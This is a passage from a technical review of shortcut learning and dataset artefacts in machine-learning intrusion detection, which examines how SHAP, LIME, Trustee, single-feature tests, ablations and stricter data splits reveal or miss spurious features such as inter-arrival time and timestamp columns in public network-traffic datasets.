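A stricter split leaves this clue in place. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) trains on the earlier rows of each CICIoT2023 capture and tests on the later ones, because neighbouring rows are nearly identical. That reduces leakage between neighbours, but both parts of a capture have the same window size.

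### What recomputing the columns would decide

The captures are public, so researchers could check the timestamp inference. They could compute the true gaps for one 100-packet window and compare the average with the published IAT value. If the published value equals the capture time divided by 20, that would confirm the inference. They could also add one year to every timestamp in a capture and rerun the original script. The true gaps would stay the same, so a correct IAT column would not change. Under the timestamp hypothesis, IAT would rise by 31,536,000 / 20 = 1,576,800 in the flood rows.

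Researchers can use existing tools to check what inter-arrival time (IAT) measures in CICIoT2023. Ramkumar, Cai and colleagues (2024) regenerated features from the captures with the dataset's own script, Generating_dataset.py, in *Diagnosing Unknown Attacks in Smart Homes Using Abductive Reasoning*. The HERA version by Vitorino and colleagues can't be used for this because it leaves out the IAT column.

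For rst_count, researchers would have to recount each flag separately for each flow and direction. The recount would show whether the column contains resets at all and, if so, whether the benign devices or the servers they contacted sent them.

Finding out what Ozechi and Okonkwoabutu's model had learned would also require retraining it with true gaps between packets and one window size for every class. If IAT still ranked first, their burstiness explanation would be much stronger for this testbed. If its importance fell sharply and the model began to confuse DoS with DDoS, the original model had probably relied heavily on recording time. Correcting IAT alone would not be enough, because with two window sizes the model could still identify the floods from Number or the flag counts. Even a corrected IAT would partly reflect how fast a Raspberry Pi can send packets, which would change with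 the attacker's hardware.

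## Can feature-importance scores tell a signature from an artefact?

Ozechi and Okonkwoabutu got their ranking from SHAP, which *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) calls the de facto standard among feature attribution methods. Because of how SHAP calculates its scores, a high score for a plausible feature doesn't support the conclusion that the model has learned how an attack works, though researchers often treat it as evidence of this.

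### How SHAP divides the credit

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one flow and its average output. Let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when the features in a set $S$ keep the flow's own values and the rest take values from other flows. With $m$ features in a set $N$, the score of feature $i$ is

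$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

SHAP scores a feature by adding it to every possible set of the other features and taking a weighted average of the resulting changes in the model's output. With only two features, each weight is one half.

Suppose every flow in a dataset has five packets. The mean IAT is then always a quarter of the duration, so the two columns carry the same information. Half the flows are slow attacks that last 100 seconds, with a mean IAT of 25 seconds. The other half are benign and last 2 seconds, with a mean IAT of 0.5 seconds. A detector gives a flow half a point if its duration exceeds 50 seconds and another half if its mean IAT exceeds 12 seconds, so every attack scores 1 and every benign flow scores 0.

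For an attack flow, the average output is 0.5 when SHAP fixes neither feature, 0.75 when it fixes one, and 1 when it fixes both. Hence

$$\phi_{\text{duration}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.75 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.75) = 0.25,$$

and mean IAT also gets 0.25. Timing accounts for the whole difference of 0.5, but each column shows only half of it. In a larger detector, a reset count that contributed 0.3 would rank above both. If a researcher deleted the duration column and retrained the detector to rely on mean IAT alone, that column's score would double, although the traffic was the same.

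A second detector gives a full point for a duration above 50 seconds and ignores mean IAT. It classifies every flow in the dataset as the first one does, but its scores are 0.5 for duration and 0 for mean IAT. Some versions of SHAP fill in missing values to fit the known ones, which here means a mean IAT of 25 whenever the duration is 100. Both detectors then get 0.25 for each column, so half of the second detector's credit goes to a column it ignores.

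Other importance scores can also give most of the credit to one of several interchangeable columns. In CICIoT2023, the column Number reveals the window size. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* reports that Number dominated the built-in importance score of XGBoost, a gradient-boosting program. Retraining without Number lowered F1 by only about 0.00002, presumably because other columns also reflect the window size.

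An overall ranking usually averages the absolute SHAP values over many flows, which favours large classes. The repaired CICIDS2017 had 738 botnet flows among about 2.3 million rows. If the reset count had an absolute SHAP value of 0.5 on each of those flows and zero elsewhere, its average would be less than 0.0002. A shortcut like the botnet's resets could easily go unnoticed unless someone ranked the features for that class separately.

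### The same scores for different causes

SHAP computes its scores from a trained model, the flow being explained and some comparison flows, with no information about how the feature values arose. Suppose two research groups publish identical tables. In the first group's captures, the long gaps are slowhttptest's pauses between fragments. In the second group's, the attacks never connected, and the gaps come from the retry timer of the attacker's operating system. Training the same classifier in the same way on either table produces the same model and the same SHAP values, even though the model has learned an attack signature in the first case and an artefact in the second. A researcher would need to inspect the captures to tell which it had learned.

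*Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats SHAP values as statistical relationships between features and predictions, and acknowledges that they cannot by themselves prove malicious intent.

It is easy to find a plausible explanation for a feature's importance after seeing its score. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement* (2026) reports that frequent server connection errors pushed a neural network strongly towards predicting denial of service. An overloaded server produces such errors, but so does an attack on a closed port, like the supposed FTP password guessing in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and a SHAP plot could look the same in both cases.

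A model can use a known artefact in the same way as a signature. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, examined CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, a dataset of 3.6 million flows whose makers recorded each type of attack in a separate period. One type was ARP spoofing, in which an attacker impersonates other devices on a local network to intercept their traffic. LightGBM, another gradient-boosting program, detected 36% of these flows from 55 features of flow behaviour, and 99.5% after Roy and Minu added six absolute timestamps.

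A linear model found 35% with or without the timestamps, because a single straight boundary can't pick out scattered periods. Its weights on the timestamps averaged 0.26, while its largest weights on behavioural features reached 5.92. Someone who judged the dataset by these weights would have missed a shortcut that LightGBM exploited almost perfectly. A low score for an artefact may therefore show only that one model doesn't use it, and another model trained on the same data still might.

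Readers can at least recognise a timestamp column by its name. In CICIoT2023, similar information is probably in a column called IAT (inter-arrival time), where a high importance score is easily mistaken for a finding about attacks.

### Queries about impossible flows

To calculate the 0.75 in the example, SHAP had to run the first detector on a five-packet flow with a duration of 100 seconds and a mean IAT of 0.5 seconds. No such flow can exist, because four gaps averaging 0.5 seconds add up to 2 seconds. The two detectors disagree only on impossible flows like this one, so the difference between their scores comes entirely from inputs that neither would receive.

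LIME, another widely used method, has the same problem. It makes many altered copies $z_j$ of a flow $x$, asks the model $f$ to score them, and fits a simple model $g$, usually a linear one, by minimising

$$\sum_j K_x(z_j)\,\big[f(z_j) - g(z_j)\big]^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $K_x$ gives more weight to copies close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated models. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. The standard version alters columns independently, so it can raise a flow's mean IAT above its maximum or add resets to a UDP flow. The training data contained nothing like these copies, so the model's outputs for them can be arbitrary.

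El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, call this problem domain blindness. They prove that an attribution method must produce the same explanation for two models if it queries only flows that obey a set of rules and both models return the same outputs for those flows. If the method also uses gradients or internal activations, these must match too. The guarantee no longer holds once the method queries flows that break the rules.

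El-Mahmoud and colleagues use four kinds of rules. Values must be possible, so a duration can't be negative. Statistics must be in order, so the mean can't exceed the maximum or fall below the minimum. TCP flags must be zero in other protocols. Columns computed from others, such as a range, must match them. They do not publish the full list of rules for each dataset. A checker would accept the impossible five-packet flow unless its rules also linked duration, packet count and mean IAT.

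### Explanations that obey the rules

El-Mahmoud and colleagues built protocol-aware versions of LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. The last two are methods for neural networks that compare a flow with a reference input. The researchers tested these versions on four datasets, using a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost. Their version of LIME first picks a protocol and draws the discrete columns from training flows with that protocol. It then alters the continuous columns and repairs any values that break a rule.

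LIME generates its copies at random, so two runs can rank features differently. The study measured repeatability as the number of features in both runs' top lists divided by the number in at least one. For example, two lists of five features score 0.67 if they share four and 0.43 if they share three. The table gives the results for standard LIME first, then for the protocol-aware version.

| Dataset | Neural network | Random forest | XGBoost |
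|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 0.17 → 0.52 | 0.23 → 0.74 | 0.15 → 0.62 |
| CICIDS2017 | 0.37 → 0.45 | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.44 → 0.50 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 1.00 → 0.48 | 1.00 → 0.69 | 1.00 → 0.43 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 1.00 → 0.39 | 1.00 → 0.86 | 1.00 → 0.60 |

In the six settings where standard LIME was perfectly repeatable, the protocol-aware version's repeatability averaged 0.575. In the other six, average repeatability rose from 0.31 with standard LIME to 0.58 with the protocol-aware version. The perfect scores therefore depended on how LIME made its copies, but the results don't show that following the protocol rules generally makes LIME less repeatable.

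Repeatability is also a weak test of an explanation. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT scored 1.0 throughout because the study ran them as fixed calculations, which give the same answer every time whether or not it is useful.

In a second test, El-Mahmoud and colleagues checked whether the features with high scores affected the model's output. They replaced top-ranked features with average values and correlated the change in output with the size of the attributions. For LIME, this correlation, called the faithfulness coefficient, changed sign in 5 of 12 comparisons. With the neural network, it fell from 0.49 to −0.30 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 but rose from −0.05 to 0.20 on NSL-KDD.

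We can't easily tell from this which version of LIME is better, because the test can itself create impossible flows. For instance, replacing a flow's mean IAT with the dataset's average may make the mean higher than the flow's maximum IAT. The study also changed the sampling and the repairs together and did not measure how often the standard methods broke the rules, so we don't know how much of the difference came from impossible flows.

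Feature rankings varied with the explanation method even when the model stayed the same. On NSL-KDD, the LIME and SHAP rankings for one neural network had a correlation of −0.14. A claim that inter-arrival time is a detector's most important feature should therefore name the explanation method and its settings.

None of these results shows whether a timing pattern comes from an attack. The separate rows that CICFlowMeter created for leftover packets would pass rules of this kind, since their durations aren't negative and their gap statistics are in order. A row that joins two connections would pass too. The rules check whether a row is possible, but a possible row may still misrepresent what happened on the network.

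El-Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the 15 highest-ranked features with a predefined list of six to eight features relevant to each attack. For FTP password guessing in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the best explanation included 40% of the listed features. No password guessing actually took place, so a higher percentage would only have meant a closer match to the features expected of it.

### Attributions as a screening tool

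Attributions are more useful for finding suspicious features than for showing that a feature is legitimate. LIME, for example, showed that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how far such successes generalise in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image classifiers on X-rays and dog photographs with planted shortcuts: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

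Researchers could use attributions to confirm that a model relied on the tag or the stripes when they knew what to look for. Attributions worked less well for the blur and did not reliably reveal a shortcut the user didn't already suspect. Sometimes they pointed to a shortcut the model wasn't using. In a study with 200 participants, attribution maps did not help people detect shortcuts, even when the researchers told them what might be there.

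Feature rankings are easier to check for flow tables than for images because every column has a name. An analyst who sees a port number or TTL at the top of a ranking has an obvious reason to be suspicious. A window size hidden in an average is harder to notice, much like blur in an image.

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, introduced Trustee, a tool that makes the comparison with protocol knowledge easier by turning a trained model into a decision tree small enough to read. Trustee trains a tree to imitate the model on a sample of the data, finds flows on which the two disagree, adds them to the data with the model's predictions as labels, and repeats. After about 50 rounds, it keeps the tree that best imitates the model and prunes it to the branches that cover the most flows. It runs the whole process about ten times and returns the tree that agrees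 most with the others.

Jacobs and colleagues applied Trustee to published detectors, then looked in the captures for the reason behind each split.

| Detector | What the tree relied on | What the analysts found in the data | What happened in a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network for recognising VPN traffic | Three bytes near the start of each sample | Most VPN samples lacked Ethernet headers, so the same positions held different fields | Altering the three bytes had no effect; altering the first 128 cut F1 from 0.96 to 0.40 |
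| Random forest on CICIDS2017 | The server's largest packet for Heartbleed; port numbers for password guessing | The Heartbleed attacker kept its connections open between requests | The forest missed all 1,000 new Heartbleed flows |
| nPrintML, which uses every header bit as a feature, on CICIDS2017 | Bits of the TTL | Attackers were outside the network, and their operating systems had different starting values | On a university's traffic, F1 was 0 for denial of service and 0.13 for port scans |
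| Kitsune on the Mirai capture | Number of packets in a time window | Attack traffic was far heavier than benign traffic | When the analysts spaced out the attack packets, anomaly scores fell to benign levels |

The port scans also show how a reset can make a shortcut fail. nPrintML had learned to recognise a scan by the absence of a second packet. In most scans on the university network, the scanner sent a reset after its SYN, and the model missed these scans because they had a second packet.

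A tree can also match a model perfectly on ordinary data and still leave out much of what the model relies on. The VPN tree reproduced every decision the neural network made on the test set. According to the tree, changing three bytes would make the network misclassify all VPN traffic. Changing them did not affect the network's accuracy, because the network could use other shortcuts.

*In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes a similar problem over several rounds. Trustee first exposed a TTL shortcut. After the researchers collected new data, it exposed another shortcut, based on the initial window size in the server's replies. LIME and SHAP results agreed with the TTL finding, but the paper calls this evidence necessary but not sufficient. It adds that even the models trained on the final data could contain further shortcuts.

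Trustee doesn't decide which splits are shortcuts. Jacobs and colleagues leave that to someone who knows the protocols and can inspect the data.

### From an attribution to a testable claim

An analyst can turn an attribution into a claim that could be refuted with new traffic by naming the feature, finding the threshold, stating the direction, proposing a cause, and predicting what will happen when that cause changes. A SHAP ranking gives only the feature. Plotting each flow's SHAP value against its feature value can suggest the threshold and direction, and a decision tree gives both directly.

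The table applies the steps to two attacks in CICIDS2017. The Heartbleed column follows the investigation by Jacobs and colleagues, who removed the largest-packet feature and found that the total time between the server's packets separated the attack from other traffic almost as well. The Slowhttptest column describes a proposed investigation.

| Step | Heartbleed | Slowhttptest |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Total time between the server's packets | Largest gap between the attacker's packets |
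| Threshold | The value that separates Heartbleed from other traffic | The value at which the model changes its answer, in seconds |
| Direction | Higher values indicate an attack | Higher values indicate an attack |
| Proposed cause | The attacker kept the connection open | The tool pauses between fragments; alternatively, the operating system retries failed connections |
| Prediction on new traffic | The model will miss attacks that close the connection after each reply | On a server that accepts every connection, the gaps will remain if the tool causes them and disappear if the retries do |

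Writing the threshold in its proper unit is a useful check. If someone had noticed that a model recognised floods in CICIoT2023 by gaps of about 83 seconds, the IAT column would have looked wrong long before anyone attributed its values to bursty traffic.

A proposed cause should be tested against at least one rival, using new traffic for which the two predict different results. For Heartbleed, Jacobs and colleagues used the original attack tool and the same packet sizes but closed each connection once the server had leaked its data. The forest's F1 fell from 1 to 0, as the timing explanation predicts. The attack needs an oversized reply, but it doesn't need the connection to stay open afterwards, so the long total time was an artefact of how the attacker had run it.

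The result also counts against the tree's first split, because the server's replies were as large as before and a forest that relied only on packet size would have found the new attacks. The comparison was with flows from the original dataset, so some of the failure could have come from other differences in the new recordings. A second batch of new attacks, recorded on the same machines but with the connections left open, would have shown how much of the failure those differences caused.

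## What do single-feature tests, ablations and stricter data splits show?

Recording new attacks, as Jacobs and colleagues did for Heartbleed, takes a testbed and a lot of work. Several easier tests need only the published data. Researchers can train a model on a single column, retrain it without certain columns, or split the rows so that the training and test sets have less in common.

### One column at a time

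In a single-feature test, a researcher trains a classifier on only one column of the dataset. A high score shows that this column separates the classes in that dataset, so any larger model that includes it could rely on it.

D’hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2022), in *Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion*, ran this test on the destination port, which many researchers keep because some attacks target particular services. They drew equal numbers of attack and benign flows from ten datasets, kept only the port and the label, and trained a small random forest. They report accuracies of 70 to 100%, where guessing would give 50%. (Their own table puts one dataset, ISCX-IDS2012, slightly lower at 66%.)

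| Dataset and attacks | Accuracy from destination port alone |
|---|---|
| CICIDS2017, all attacks | 91.8% |
| CICIDS2017, port scan | 98.4% |
| CICIDS2017, botnet | 97.4% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, all attacks | 89.7% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, infiltration (two subsets) | 55.2% and 63.7% |
| CIC-DoS2017, denial of service | 71.6% |
| ISCX-IDS2012, DDoS | 57.9% |

The score depends on how much the attacked ports overlap with the ports the simulated users visit. A port scan touches thousands of ports that no simulated user contacts, while a web flood goes to port 80, which ordinary browsing also uses. Dataset makers could therefore lower the score to 50% by giving every port the same mix of attack and benign traffic, without changing how any attack works.

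Testing on equal numbers of attack and benign flows also overstates how well the port identifies attacks. On CICIDS2017 the forest found 99.1% of the attacks, but it also flagged 15.4% of the benign flows left out when the classes were balanced. With about four benign flows for every attack, as in the full dataset, its precision would be 0.991 / (0.991 + 4 × 0.154), or 62%, compared with 87% on the balanced test set.

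The same test on timestamps gave about 70% accuracy on UNSW-NB15 and at least 85% on the other datasets with timestamps, because the forest learned when the attacks took place.

A year later, D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues tried an even simpler model on 17 security datasets in *Castles Built on Sand*. For each column, they looked for the one threshold that best separates attacks from benign traffic. They scored it by AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5. For a single threshold, AUROC is the average of the share of attacks it catches and the share of benign flows it lets through.

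In Engelen and colleagues' repaired CICIDS2017, the five best columns for detecting denial of service scored between 0.858 and 0.899. Four of them were timing columns: the largest gap between the client's packets, the mean gap between the server's packets, the flow duration and the sum of the client's gaps. DoS Hulk, a flood, makes up about nine tenths of the class, so a threshold that caught only the slow attacks could not score above roughly 0.55. The timing columns must therefore separate Hulk from benign traffic too, and Hulk's timing in this dataset depends heavily on an incorrect header, one web page and one route.

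D'hooge and colleagues then merged the Institute's datasets. The best single-column score for denial of service fell to 0.817, and no gap or duration column remained in the top five, although two rate columns did. One would expect this if the best timing threshold differed between testbeds. However, the comparison isn't clean, because the merged table had about 20 fewer columns, and some of the missing ones may have been timing columns. For botnets, by contrast, mean IAT entered the top five only after the merger. The reset count wasn't in the top five for any attack, before or after the merger.

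A real attack signature can score as highly as an artefact in a single-feature test. A threshold on reset counts would probably detect most of an RST-FIN flood, and should also work on other networks. In USB-IDS-1, a denial-of-service dataset, the smallest gap between the client's packets scored above 0.95 and the client's initial window size scored 0.999. The gap may reflect the attack, while the window size depends heavily on the operating system. *Individual Packet Features are a Risk to Model Generalisation* links such scores to data of low complexity, and *IoTGeM* (2024) adds that even packet size can act as an identifier, giving high accuracy but generalising very poorly.

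A low score doesn't rule out a column as a shortcut either. If an attack ran from 10:00 to 10:20, with benign traffic before and after, one threshold on the time of day would separate the two badly, but two thresholds would separate them very well.

### Ranking columns without a classifier

Wang and colleagues avoid the choice of classifier altogether. Their tool, BiasSeeker, measures how much the value of a packet field $X$ reveals about the label $Y$, using mutual information:

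$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)}.$$

A field with many different values will match some labels by luck. BiasSeeker therefore subtracts the amount expected by chance, $E[I]$, and rescales the result using the entropies $H$, which measure how unpredictable the field and the label are:

$$\text{AMI}(X,Y) = \frac{I(X;Y) - E[I]}{\max\{H(X), H(Y)\} - E[I]}.$$

A score near 0 means that the field and the label are no more associated than chance would produce, and a score of 1 means that each determines the other. An analyst then checks whether each of the highest-scoring fields has a plausible connection to the class and stays stable in other environments.

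Wang and colleagues say that a high score is necessary but not sufficient for a shortcut, and they leave the final decision to a person. But a high score is necessary only for fields that predict the label on their own. For example, attacks might have short gaps over TCP and long gaps over UDP, while benign flows have the reverse. If all four combinations of protocol and gap are equally common, neither field predicts the label by itself and both score zero, yet a two-level decision tree that uses both classifies every flow correctly. The reset column in the repaired CICIDS2017 may work similarly, since it seems useful for finding botnet traffic only after other columns have been used to identify calls to the controller.

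Wang and colleagues tested BiasSeeker on 19 datasets of encrypted traffic. Many TCP packets carry a timestamp from the sender's clock. In the malware datasets, the association between these timestamps and the label dropped sharply when they were replaced with relative times, so the absolute clock values contained information about the label that the pace of the traffic did not.

They also compared captures of the same applications on a fast, stable link and on a slow link that lost packets. The KL divergence between the two, which is zero for identical distributions, was 2.36 for TCP window size, 0.53 for TCP flags and 0.06 for packet length. Flags therefore changed more with network quality than packet lengths did. However, BiasSeeker analyses individual packets, and nobody appears to have used it on flow-level IAT or reset counts.

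### A weak model as a warning

Published results on Edge-IIoTset, a dataset of traffic from industrial sensors, cluster above 99%. Galal (2026), in *Provenance, Not Behaviour*, audited the dataset using single-column tests and a deliberately weak classifier, and traced a possible reason for these results to how the dataset's makers filled in missing values. They had processed the benign and attack captures separately. When a packet lacked a certain field, the software wrote "0" in one set of captures and "0.0" in the other.

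Users who follow the dataset's instructions treat seven such columns as categories, which makes "0" and "0.0" different categories. In four of the columns, this difference was enough to label all 157,800 rows of the smaller published table correctly. The fault is easy to miss because common software reads both spellings as the same number when it loads the file.

Galal included Gaussian naive Bayes as a check for flaws in the data. This classifier treats features as independent within each class, so it can't learn the combinations of features that a hard detection problem should require. With the supplied instructions, it still reached a perfect macro-F1 in all 15 test rounds, which suggests that some column is a copy of the label. After Galal gave every missing value the same spelling and made some smaller corrections, its score fell to 0.70, while that of the best of the six models fell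 only to 0.95.

A weak model exposes only the leaks it can use, so its poor performance does not guarantee that the data are clean. The linear model that Roy and Minu tested, for example, could not use the timestamps.

Galal also acknowledges that a legitimate feature can separate two classes perfectly. The audit therefore tested the suspected mechanism by checking whether the spelling of a missing value predicts the label. The result was unambiguous because no attack can influence that spelling. Timing columns don't allow such a clean check, since a long gap can come from either the network or the flow meter.

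### Why timing columns have to be removed together

Ablation is the reverse of a single-feature test. A researcher removes a column, retrains the model and compares the scores. If the score falls, the column contained useful information that the others lacked. If it doesn't, either that information didn't help the model or other columns also contained it.

For mean IAT the second explanation is almost always possible, because duration and packet count determine it. Deleting the duration as well doesn't help, since dividing the packet count by the packet rate recovers it. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* checked eight such identities between CICFlowMeter columns, for example that bytes per second equals total bytes divided by duration, and found that they held for every unaltered test flow.

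An ablation of timing therefore has to remove the gaps, the duration, the rates and the active and idle times at once, which make up a large part of a typical table. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026) lists 45 features shared by two of the Institute's datasets, and 25 of them are timing columns of these kinds. Removing all 25 would show whether timing affects the model's results, but not which aspect of timing does. Adding them back one at a time to a model trained on the other 20 would tell us more about which ones matter.

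The substitutes for reset counts are less obvious, but a refused connection's row also shows two packets and no data. A botnet detector that had learned to recognise refused connections in CICIDS2017 could still recognise them without the reset column, and its score might not change.

A fall in score after ablation shows how much the model's accuracy depends on the removed feature on that test set, but not whether the pattern in that feature comes from the attack or from an artefact. For example, a Slowhttptest detector would lose accuracy without its timing columns whether the long gaps came from the tool or from retries.

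### Splitting by time and by conversation

Flows from the same attack resemble each other, and a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial control systems, finds the same problem. It recommends splitting by time, but warns that leaks can remain, for example when researchers scale the data before splitting it or choose alarm thresholds using the test set.

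The two ways to split by time give very different results. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* compares both with a random split on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, training on 60% of the flows in each case. The table gives macro-F1.

| Training data | Random forest | LightGBM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 60% | 0.807 | 0.824 | 0.786 |
| Earliest 60% of each class | 0.787 | 0.811 | 0.796 |
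| Earliest 60% of the whole dataset | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.021 |

The sharp drop in the last row is not evidence of shortcuts. The attacks took place on different days, so seven attack classes occur only in the test set, and a classifier can't name a class that was missing from its training data. Even a detector that had learned perfect signatures for the earlier attacks would do badly here.

Splitting each class by time avoids this problem, and the scores hardly change. The paper concludes that traffic within a class drifts little over the period. But most classes come from one or two short attacks, so the first 60% and the last 40% share the same machines, tool settings and route. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* also split each attack family by time, using the corrected CICIDS2017, and found that a random forest's detection rate fell only from 100% to 99.5%.

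*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* includes a control in which the models train on shuffled labels. Macro-F1 dropped to 0.065, close to the 1/15 expected from guessing among 15 classes, and the paper cites this as confirmation that nothing leaks. The control can detect a programming error that passes test labels to the model, but not a shortcut, because shuffling the labels also breaks the link between an artefact and its label. A table that included the attack times would also pass this test.

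The class sizes in that experiment show how repetitive some attacks are. Removing duplicates and invalid rows left 54 flows in the FTP password-guessing class, against 160,939 benign ones. So few distinct flows are what one would expect from attempts that only ever reached a closed port.

Moczkodan and Ragab (2026), in *Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?*, ran into the same scheduling problem on CICIDS2017. When they trained on the first 80% of the week, only two of their 13 classes remained in the test set. They then grouped flows by conversation, keeping all flows with the same addresses, ports and protocol on the same side of the split. A random forest's macro-F1 barely changed, from 0.77 with a random split to 0.78 with the grouped one.

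A transformer, a neural network that here read sequences of up to 20 flows, fell from 0.78 with the random split to 0.55 with the grouped split. However, the padding also differed between the two tests, and about 73% of the sequences were short enough to need it. Moczkodan and Ragab repeated the last flow to fill the gaps in the random split, but used blanks, which the network was set to ignore, in the grouped split. When they used blanks with the random split too, the score was 0.53, so the grouped split had not lowered it. The transformer had been relying on the repeated flows, an artefact of the researchers' own preprocessing, rather than on memorised conversations.

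The random forest's stable score is also weaker evidence than it seems. Each new source port in a flood counts as a new "conversation", so nearly identical connections made seconds apart by the same attacker can still be divided between the training and test sets.

### Holding out whole captures

A capture-disjoint split keeps all flows from one recording on the same side of the split. Roy and Minu used it for the most detailed of these comparisons, on the 3,617,388 flows of CyberFlowIoT-GICAP. Of these flows, 849,395 come from a separate benign recording and the rest from 126 captures covering seven types of attack. In *Labelled IoT flow-based network traffic dataset for cyberattack detection*, Martínez, Cambra and colleagues (2026) describe the source as one isolated laboratory network of Raspberry Pi devices. They labelled attack flows using recorded time markers and the attacker's fixed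 address.

For each type of attack, Roy and Minu put 80% of the captures in the training set and 20% in the test set, and repeated this with three random draws. They trained four models to separate attack from benign traffic. The 55 behavioural features cover traffic volume, packet sizes, duration, inter-arrival times and TCP flags. The table gives the average macro-F1 in per cent.

| Features | LightGBM | Random forest | Neural network | Linear model |
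|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 75, without timestamps | 88.36 | 89.11 | 88.66 | 89.86 |
| Without host addresses (69) | 88.07 | 89.09 | 88.65 | 89.33 |
| Behaviour only (55) | 92.58 | 92.59 | 92.55 | 90.62 |
| Behaviour and six absolute timestamps (61) | 99.28 | 97.37 | 84.07 | 90.62 |

Removing the ports and application details raised the first three models' scores on unseen captures by about four points, which suggests that the deleted columns described particular recordings. The evidence is thin, though. The scores had standard deviations of six to eight points over the three draws, much more than the differences between the three models. On behavioural features, all three had a standard deviation of 8.18, which suggests that the choice of captures mattered far more than the choice of model.

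The timestamps helped LightGBM and the random forest even though no capture was in both the training and test sets. The makers recorded each type of attack in its own period, so a tree that has learned the dates of the denial-of-service experiments also correctly classifies an unseen denial-of-service capture. It can then use behaviour to separate the attack from benign flows in the same period. The time markers used for labelling may have made the timestamps even more useful.

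The linear model did not improve, and the neural network lost more than eight points. The network's recall for denial of service fell from 99.9% to an average of 72.5%, with a standard deviation of 47.6. Three runs would give these figures if two detected nearly all the attacks and one detected about 18%, so a single failed run may explain most of the loss.

Roy and Minu also trained LightGBM on a random split.

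| Features | Attack recall, separate captures (%) | Attack recall, random split (%) | Macro-F1, separate captures (%) | Macro-F1, random split (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 80.60 | 93.49 | 88.36 | 87.99 |
| Without host addresses | 79.65 | 93.65 | 88.07 | 88.00 |
| Behaviour only | 89.25 | 94.45 | 92.58 | 88.65 |
| Behaviour and timestamps | 99.86 | 99.42 | 99.28 | 99.57 |

Random splitting raised attack recall by as much as 14 percentage points, which Roy and Minu attribute to flows from the same session appearing in both the training and test data. Yet macro-F1 fell for three of the four feature sets. With behavioural features alone, precision fell from 86.8% on separate captures to 73.4% on the random split. Leakage should make a test easier, so it can't fully explain these drops. The two test sets also contain different traffic, and the captures used for testing may by chance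 include fewer benign flows that resemble attacks. Roy and Minu divided the separate benign recording at random in both cases, so the stricter split applied only to the 126 captures.

Researchers often look for shortcuts by comparing a model's scores on a random split and a stricter one. The two scores are almost the same in the last row of the table, even though absolute timestamps are the clearest shortcut in the study. A small gap therefore shows only that the model does not depend on anything specific to one capture.

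### Attacks that were easy, and one that disappeared

LightGBM, the random forest and the neural network detected more than 99.8% of the denial-of-service, scanning and SQL-injection (database commands sent through a web form) flows from behaviour alone. Roy and Minu call these patterns "invariant signatures". The patterns held across captures, but all the captures came from one testbed, and a single machine launched 99.5% of the attack flows outside the ARP-spoofing class. Its operating system, tools and route to the victims may have stayed the same throughout. The patterns have not been tested with a different attacker or network.

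The study can't show what role IAT or resets played, because it always adds or removes the 55 behavioural features together. The scans may have been easy to find because closed ports answer with resets, or because every reply took about the same time on the laboratory link.

All four models found between 35.5% and 35.7% of the ARP spoofing flows from behaviour. The testbed's data hub produced 37% of all ARP spoofing flows. If the flows the models found are largely the hub's, the models may have recognised its usual traffic instead of the interception.

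Three of the four models found 27.8% of the DNS beacons using all 75 features, but none found any using behaviour alone. Roy and Minu conclude that the models had memorised the attacker's address. That is plausible, but they don't report beaconing results with only the host addresses removed, so the ports and application details may also have contributed.

Beaconing may still have a timing signature despite the recall of zero. The dataset has 1,611 beacon flows among more than a million benign ones in the same captures, and each beacon looks like an ordinary lookup. Beaconing shows in the regular interval between flows, so Roy and Minu recommend grouping flows over time, though they did not test this.

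### Holding out a device

The result of a stricter split also depends on what the researcher holds out. Galal rebuilt Edge-IIoTset from its raw captures so that the spelling of missing values no longer revealed the label, then withheld all benign traffic from one device at a time. On a random split, a random forest had a balanced accuracy (the average of the recall for attacks and for benign traffic) of 0.9988. It did just as well when the withheld device was a soil moisture, water level or acidity sensor, and reached 0.91 for the temperature and humidity sensor. For the device that used Modbus, a protocol for controlling machinery, it scored 0.51, about the same as guessing.

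A researcher who withheld only the soil-moisture sensor would have concluded that the detector copes well with new devices. Even the full series of tests varies only the benign traffic, because the attack packets in the training and test sets come from the same recordings.

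## Do the learned patterns hold on another network?

Even when researchers hold out whole captures or devices for testing, the training and test data still come from one testbed. In a cross-dataset test, they train a detector on one dataset and run it, without retraining, on a dataset recorded on another network.

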